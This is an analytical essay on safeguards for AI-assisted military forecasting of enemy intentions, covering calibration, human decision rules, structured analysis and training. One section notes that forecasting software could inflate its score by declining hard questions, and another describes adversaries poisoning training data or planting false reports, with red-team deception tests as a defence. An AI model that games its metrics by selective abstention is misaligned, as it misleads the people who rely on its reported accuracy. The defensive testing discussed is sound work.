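A White House framework of October 2024 applied to intelligence reports more broadly and barred agencies from issuing any based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. President Trump ordered a review of the previous administration's AI policies in January 2025, and it is unclear whether agencies still have to follow the framework. The rule would also be easy to avoid, since an analyst could make a few changes to an AI-written report and claim that it no longer rested on AI alone.

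China's armed forces do not publish their operational manuals, so outsiders rely on official statements and military journals. In a 2021 position paper for a UN conference, China called for weapons to remain under human control. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Articles in the Chinese military's newspaper have argued that AI should assist commanders rather than replace them. But China's leaders have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, which gives them a reason to want AI that does more than assist. None of these sources shows what a Chinese commander must do with an AI estimate.

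### Whether a human decision protects judgment

Supporters of requiring a human decision can point to 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He knew the system was new and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. A person in his position can draw on knowledge that a machine lacks, and superiors or courts can hold that person responsible.

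Petrov's judgment helped because he had his own reasons to doubt the warning. Kahn argues that just placing a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and that the extra work can overload people under stress. Kahn cites the launch of F/A-18 jets from aircraft carriers, when pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Kahn would put more effort into testing, training and clear responsibility.

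The F/A-18 comparison applies poorly to estimating an enemy's intentions. The Navy has launched these jets many thousands of times, each launch shows within seconds whether the computer was right, and nobody is trying to deceive it. No system that forecasts intentions has a comparable record, so there is less reason to keep people from intervening. But Kahn's criticism of nominal human control does not depend on the comparison.

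Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill make a similar criticism in *Trust in AI*, a paper from RUSI, a British defence research institute. They argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate, because more oversight of the technology won't prevent people from misusing it. They want commanders who understand AI well enough to challenge it, and changes to their training and headquarters.

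*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes a scene that shows how little a person may check before making a decision. A Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut looks at a screen showing enemy markers with confidence scores. An armoured column has halted nearby, and the AI suggests that this may indicate an artillery staging point. The captain requests a strike without needing the full video feeds or the reports behind the suggestion.

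Matei and Reed present this as a good use of AI. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions only up to a point, and they want software to give each officer only the information needed. In the scene, a human makes the decision, but the judgment about the column's purpose comes from software, and the captain has little to test it against. Matei and Reed acknowledge that people who trust AI too much could in effect end up taking orders from it.

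Requiring a human to decide whether to accept an AI system's warnings makes the accepted warnings more reliable only if that person can tell correct warnings from false ones. Suppose a system issues 100 warnings of attack, 60 of them correct. One commander accepts 90 of them but can't tell which are correct. Of those 90, 54 are correct, which is still 60%. Another commander has independent reports and rejects 30 of the 40 false warnings, along with six correct ones. Now 54 of the 64 accepted warnings are correct, or 84%. Both commanders comply with the requirement, and experiments in which officers rejected some AI advice don't show which commander is more typical, because rejecting advice helps only when the advice is wrong.

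A rule about who decides also takes effect only after software has selected and summarised the reports and perhaps ranked the enemy's options. A commander can have full authority over the reserves and still be 90% sure of an attack when the evidence supports 60%. Requiring a human decision therefore does more to make someone accountable than to prevent overconfidence. It could add to overconfidence if the analysts expect the commander to question the forecast while the commander assumes the analysts already have. Something similar may have happened before the Minab strike, since some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

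## Calibration safeguards and the evidence for them

Requiring a person to make the final decision does little to keep that person's confidence in line with the evidence. Other safeguards adjust the forecast or change how people read it. Researchers have tested some of these on working intelligence analysts, and the results don't always favour the methods that agencies teach.

### Keeping score

A staff can find out whether its forecasts are overconfident only if it writes them down. Each log entry needs a date, a probability, a deadline and a definition of what will count as an attack, so that nobody can reinterpret the forecast later. It should also record the software version and how likely the commander thought an attack was. After the deadline, someone enters the outcome and calculates the Brier score.

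It takes many logged forecasts to detect overconfidence. Suppose a system has given a 90% chance of attack on 20 occasions. If its forecasts are well calibrated, about 18 attacks should follow, and the chance of 15 or fewer is only about 4%. (This is the sum of C(20, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(20−*k*) for *k* from 0 to 15.) An inspector could therefore treat 15 or fewer attacks as a sign of overconfidence. The table shows how often that test would indicate overconfidence.

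| How often attacks really follow a "90%" warning | Chance of 15 or fewer attacks in 20 cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 59% |
| 60% | 95% |

A test of 20 cases would almost certainly detect the overconfidence of a system whose warnings, issued at 90% confidence, come true 60% of the time. But a system whose warnings come true 80% of the time would pass nearly two times in three. An equally strict test of 70 cases would catch that second system about three times in four. These calculations assume independent cases, and 20 daily forecasts about the same border are closer to one case than to 20. Results from an earlier version of the software are also weaker evidence about a new version.

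Armies can test people's calibration much faster by asking about facts with known answers. Friedman reports in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that testing a class of officials and giving them individual feedback took about 20 minutes. He has published code that automates the work.

Whether feedback improves calibration is less certain. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites weather forecasters as people who get frequent feedback and are well calibrated. But *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in which 69 doctors in training each diagnosed 12 cases, and about half of the doctors received feedback. The doctors were overconfident on average, and feedback did not improve their calibration. It made them less confident about the cases they had diagnosed correctly and had no clear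 effect on their confidence about the cases they had got wrong. A staff that learns the outcomes of only a few crises a year gets even less feedback than these doctors did.

Even if scoring improves nobody's judgment, it can show which forecasters and systems to rely on. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a journal article with almost the same title as Heuer's book, recounts that a National Academy of Sciences report urged American agencies in 2011 to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. The agencies' research arm, IARPA, responded by sponsoring the forecasting tournaments that identified the superforecasters.

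### Correcting the stated probability

Once a log shows how far a forecaster's figures are from the truth, a formula can adjust them:

logit(*p*′) = *a* · logit(*p*) + *b*

Here *p* is the stated probability, *p*′ is the corrected one, and logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of *a* below 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and a value above 1 pushes them towards 0 or 100%. A negative *b* lowers all of them.

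Friedman's officials can serve as an illustration. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Converting these four figures to logits gives two equations:

2.20*a* + *b* = 0.28
−2.20*a* + *b* = −0.75

Adding them gives *b* ≈ −0.24, and subtracting them gives *a* ≈ 0.24. A stated 75% has a logit of 1.10, which becomes 0.24 × 1.10 − 0.24 ≈ 0.02, or about 51%. The formula can't correct a forecast of 0 or 100%, whose logit is infinite, so software would have to keep forecasts just short of those values.

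Friedman's rule of thumb, which needs no formula, is to treat anything that seems likely as closer to 60% than to 90%. He advises doing the same with other people's estimates. This could go wrong if several people in a headquarters correct the same estimate. If an analyst uses a formula to correct 90% to 57% and the commander applies it again, the result is 46%, and an attack first judged likely now appears unlikely. Every figure therefore needs a label showing whether someone has already corrected it.

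According to Mandel and Tetlock, making real intelligence forecasts more extreme improved their calibration, both in an IARPA tournament and in strategic intelligence reports, because the forecasters had been too cautious. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, for example, a stated 80% becomes 89%. The officials' formula corrects in the opposite direction and would have made these forecasts much worse, so a staff has to derive its correction from its own record.

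A correction fitted to a system's peacetime forecasts may fail in war. Suppose that in peacetime 10% of build-ups lead to an attack, and that when the system puts the chance of attack at 90%, an attack follows 60% of the time. Such a warning raises the odds of attack from 1:9 to 6:4, multiplying them by 13.5. If half of all build-ups lead to an attack in wartime, the same warning raises the odds from 1:1 to 13.5:1, a 93% chance. Software that still corrected 90% to 60% would leave the commander far too doubtful that an attack was coming.

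The estimate can also be too high. If attacks still follow only 10% of build-ups, but the enemy stages warning signs until false warnings are five times as common, a warning multiplies the odds of an attack by just 2.7. The right figure is then 23%, not 60%. Engineers can refit the formula to wartime forecasts once they have enough outcomes. Until then, a display could show both the original and the corrected figure, with the dates of the forecasts behind the correction.

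### Several explanations and their sources

A display can give the commander a set of probabilities, such as 45% for an exercise, 30% for an attack and 25% for a bluff, instead of a single figure for an attack. The figures must add up to 100%, which counters people's tendency to accept whichever hypothesis someone puts to them. Beside each explanation, the display can list the reports that support it, with a code for each original source to prevent double counting. In an interview for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, a government official said that analysts need a language model to cite its sources accurately so that they can verify its statements.

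Intelligence agencies already teach a method for comparing explanations, the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which Heuer designed. An analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, taking account of how credible the item is. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistent items is judged most likely. American law has required agencies to use structured techniques like this since 2004, according to Mandel and Tetlock. When members of an online forum suggested testing the method in 2010, Heuer doubted that a realistic experiment was feasible and was inclined to "stick with my common sense judgment".

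Trials of the method have had mixed results at best. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reviews one in which 50 intelligence analysts weighed four hypotheses against 12 items of evidence. The half trained in the method were no more accurate than the others, reasoned less consistently, and may have made larger errors in their probabilities. The training may have shown no benefit partly because 80% of the untrained analysts drew up a similar grid on their own, so the trial compared the method with something quite close to it.

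In another trial, 191 law students judged a suspect's guilt. Those who had learned the method reached much the same judgments as the others, and only about a third of them used the grid. Dhami and colleagues tested the grid's layout on 161 university staff and students. Putting the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to rely on evidence that supports a hypothesis and neglect the rest, but Heuer's layout did not. In a separate test, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias in the first place, though a paper exercise may not reproduce the pressure of working for a general who has already chosen a view.

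The method also leaves out base rates. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that it departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much likelier than others. Suppose 10% of build-ups lead to an attack and the rest are exercises. One item of evidence is inconsistent with an attack and two with an exercise, so the grid ranks an attack first. If each item is four times less likely under the hypothesis it contradicts, the evidence multiplies the odds of attack by 4²/4 = 4, from 1:9 to 4:9. The chance of attack is then 31%, and an exercise is still more than twice as likely.

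Training in probability has a better record. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts brief instruction in how to organise the numbers in a problem. At least immediately afterwards, their probabilities added up better and came closer to Bayes' rule, though probabilities that add up can still be wrong.

In the trial with 50 analysts, processing their estimates mathematically helped more than the grid did. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Fusion software could do this instantly. Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, so it would have done little for the Israeli analysts of 1973, who shared a wrong premise about Egypt.

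### Writing down a human estimate first

Analysts can record their own probability estimate before seeing the software's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls later judgments towards it. Hughes and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an AI report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers still see the threat as high after human analysts judge it to be lower. If the log holds the analyst's first estimate, the software's estimate and the analyst's final one, it will also show whether analysts improve the software's forecasts or make them worse.

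A person's own first estimate can also become an anchor. Friedman cites evidence that people's initial intuitions influence their later judgments, and the officials he studied had badly overconfident intuitions. A general who has written down 90% in front of the staff may defend it against a sound AI estimate of 60%. Recording the estimate privately would make it easier to revise. The staff could also decide in advance how to combine the two figures, for instance by averaging them to get 75%, although the best weights depend on the track records of the general and the AI.

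Having people answer a question before they see an AI's answer does not stop the AI from making them overconfident. In one experiment, people answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answers, and overconfidence more than doubled among those who also saw the model's confidence. To measure the benefit of answering first, researchers would have to compare people who do so with people who see the AI's answer from the start.

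An analyst can record an estimate in a minute or two, but the estimate is not fully independent if the analyst has spent the morning reading AI-written summaries. To get an independent estimate, the staff would need at least one analyst who works from the original reports, which takes far longer.

### Letting the software decline

A forecasting system can also be built to withhold a probability. Its developers record the test conditions, such as the adversary, the region and the mix of sensors, and the software compares each new case with them. If the differences are too great, it displays "no forecast: outside tested conditions". Showing 50% instead would be misleading, because a commander could take it as a finding that an attack is as likely as not.

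AI often does worse in unfamiliar conditions. Probasco and colleagues note that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits, and that users can't always tell when a model is getting worse. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data diverged from what they had learned. These failures are a good reason to want a system that can decline to give an estimate, but they don't show how reliably software can recognise an unfamiliar case.

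A system can improve its score by declining to answer hard questions, even if its forecasts get no better. Suppose it has a Brier score of 0.15 on 80 familiar cases and 0.40 on 20 unfamiliar ones, for an average of 0.20. If it declines the 20 unfamiliar cases, its score improves to 0.15, although its forecasts for the other 80 are the same. A supplier could make the software decline every difficult question, so buyers should ask what share of questions it answers as well as how accurate the answers are.

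A system that declines to estimate intentions in unfamiliar situations may decline at the start of a war. A commander could then mistake the lack of an estimate for a sign that there is no threat, and an enemy who knew the system's limits could behave oddly on purpose to make it decline. The opposite failure, in which the system gives an estimate when it should decline, is harder to notice. An enemy may change its plans while its visible behaviour stays familiar, as Hamas did before October 2023, and the system would not decline.

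People can also limit what they use a forecast for. Benjamin Zala, in a policy brief included in Toni Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (August 2025), recommends restricting the uses of AI-assisted warning of a nuclear attack. He would prioritize tasks such as working out how to evade incoming weapons, where acting on a false warning does less harm than a retaliatory strike would.

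### Tests with planted evidence

An enemy can corrupt the data a system learns from, or plant false reports during a crisis. Armies can use an exercise to test whether planted reports mislead the system. One team writes down its real plan and tries to make the system forecast a different one, using dummy vehicles, staged radio traffic and invented informants. Testers compare the system's Brier score with and without the deception, and give the same material to human analysts.

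They can also count how many false reports it takes to change a forecast. In the border example, where each report multiplies the odds by four, two planted reports would raise the chance of attack from 10% to 64% if the software treated them as genuine and independent. It might take many more to mislead a system that looked for missing fuel deliveries or soldiers' phone calls.

Corrupted training data is harder to find. Sarah Logan, in another of the ANU briefs, warns that intelligence agencies cannot easily check the data behind a commercial language model for outside interference. Ashley Deeks recommends contracts that let a defence ministry see a supplier's datasets, training process and known limitations. She also suggests that the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) test how their AI systems interact, as partners and as opponents.

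Developers can include deliberately misleading examples in a system's training so that it learns to resist them. Hughes and colleagues describe this technique but leave attacks on national security systems to future research. Too much of this training could make a system dismiss honest evidence. In the border example, software that always expected staging would show a 13% chance of attack even after a genuine report that should raise it to 31%.

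Good tests take months and need officers skilled at deception. Even then, passing shows only that the software can handle the tricks those officers thought of, and the officers may think more like their own army than like the enemy's.

### Training users and showing uncertainty

Short training in forecasting produces small but consistent gains. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. Friedman's two-minute briefing improved scores by about 6% in an immediate test. If the longer training helped his officials as much as it helped the tournament forecasters, their average score would fall from 0.280 to between 0.249 and 0.263. That is about the same as, or worse than, the score they would get by always answering 50%.

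Those courses taught people to make forecasts, and reading an AI's forecast may require other skills. In the Turing Institute study of this question, Hughes and colleagues interviewed 30 analysts and other government staff, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior British officials used the output of a fictional AI classifier to respond to an imaginary threat to an election.

The officials scrutinised the AI much more than they usually scrutinise other intelligence. They trusted it more to detect an event than to explain the cause, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. Some asked how the developers had trained and tested the model. Others had trouble following the answers, and the officials with technical knowledge came to dominate the discussion. One participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision.

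Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend reports that any official can understand, with technical details available on request. They also propose basic training, short expert briefings before important decisions, and official accreditation of AI systems. The exercise supports the case for plain language, but it did not measure whether the officials' beliefs were accurate. The officials also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

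One of the study's proposals could hide overconfidence. Analysts would summarize a model's technical measures as its accuracy and its past consistency, then combine the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would not reveal whether a system that is accurate overall is still overconfident in its 90% estimates. An analyst checking a 90% warning would learn more from how often earlier warnings at that level proved correct.

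Research has not found one reliably good format for displaying uncertainty. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for the US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a study in which intelligence analysts responded slightly more to probabilities given in words than to visual displays, but were inconsistent with every format. Another study found that a visual display of uncertainty significantly increased trust for 58% of participants who began with a negative view of AI. The increase in trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the AI too little.

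The review found that people benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain. In one medical study, an AI assistant flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each side, which led experts to review more of those cases. A military system might display "60%, because the bridging equipment fits an attack or an exercise, and no source has reported on orders". This shows the staff what evidence is missing, whereas a longer argument for one conclusion may only make readers surer of it. Dreslin and Baweja had also designed an interview study of analysts at four national laboratories, but had not yet carried it out.

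### The CSET and ANU recommendations

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025) and the ANU briefs discuss many of the same issues for different readers. The CSET paper addresses commanders whose units use AI in operations. The ANU briefs mainly concern a government's decision to go to war, and each gives its authors' views rather than an agreed list.

| Problem | CSET | ANU briefs |
|---|---|---|
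| When to use AI | Commanders set the time, place and context, and change settings as conditions change | Humans keep the decision to use force, with limits on some uses of AI warnings |
| Preparing people | Train operators, and examine those involved in lethal operations | Give senior experts and leaders basic training in how AI works |
| Finding faults | Certify units regularly and document incidents | Question AI output routinely, run mock attacks and review errors |
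| Who is responsible | A Responsible AI Officer in each unit | Political and military leaders, with an oversight body to advise them |

CSET's recommendations are easier for an army to adopt, because they resemble its existing programmes for weapons safety and accident reporting. The ANU briefs focus more on faults that a single unit could not fix, such as a supplier's hidden data or a government department that has stopped questioning its software. Yee-Kuang Heng, for example, wants Australia's strategic assessment staff to have a standing role in challenging AI-assisted intelligence.

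Neither approach guarantees a calibration record. CSET recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists. These could include Brier scores, but figures on speed alone would also meet the recommendation. Incident reports are a poor substitute because people file them after something has gone wrong. Nobody can tell from twenty reports of false warnings whether a system is overconfident without also counting the warnings that came true.

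### Time and distrust

Commanders want AI largely because it is fast, and safeguards slow it down. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or even days. Hughes and colleagues accept that checking AI output by hand could use up the time saved. In the ANU collection, Osonde Osoba imagines a country whose slow procedures for responsible AI weaken deterrence because an adversary expects the country to respond too late.

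This objection is strong for an air-defence crew with three minutes to act and much weaker for a staff watching a border for a week. Training and deception tests take place before a crisis, and software can correct a probability or decline to forecast instantly. During the crisis, staff need much time only to make the human estimate, compare explanations and trace sources. The commander can also take modest precautions, such as putting the troops on alert, while the staff keeps checking.

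Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that cutting the time for checks can build automation bias into an organisation's procedures, because its members come to see the checks as redundant.

Safeguards might also make people reject good advice. The British officials already demanded more assurance from AI than from other sources, and constant reminders of its faults could add to their distrust. But Dreslin and Baweja cite a study in which users lost less trust after an AI's mistake if it had reported its uncertainty. A system that accurately reports 60% confidence may therefore lose less trust when its estimate is wrong than one that reports 90%.

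Erskine recommends building in warnings about a system's limits, but a general notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell the commander how far to adjust a forecast, or in which direction. It could also make people doubt everything equally, as Mandel and Tetlock feared blanket warnings about overconfidence would. A line such as "attacks followed 12 of the last 20 warnings at this level" lets the commander lower a 90% forecast to about 60% without dismissing it. If attacks had followed 19 of the 20, the same line would give a sceptical commander good reason to act.
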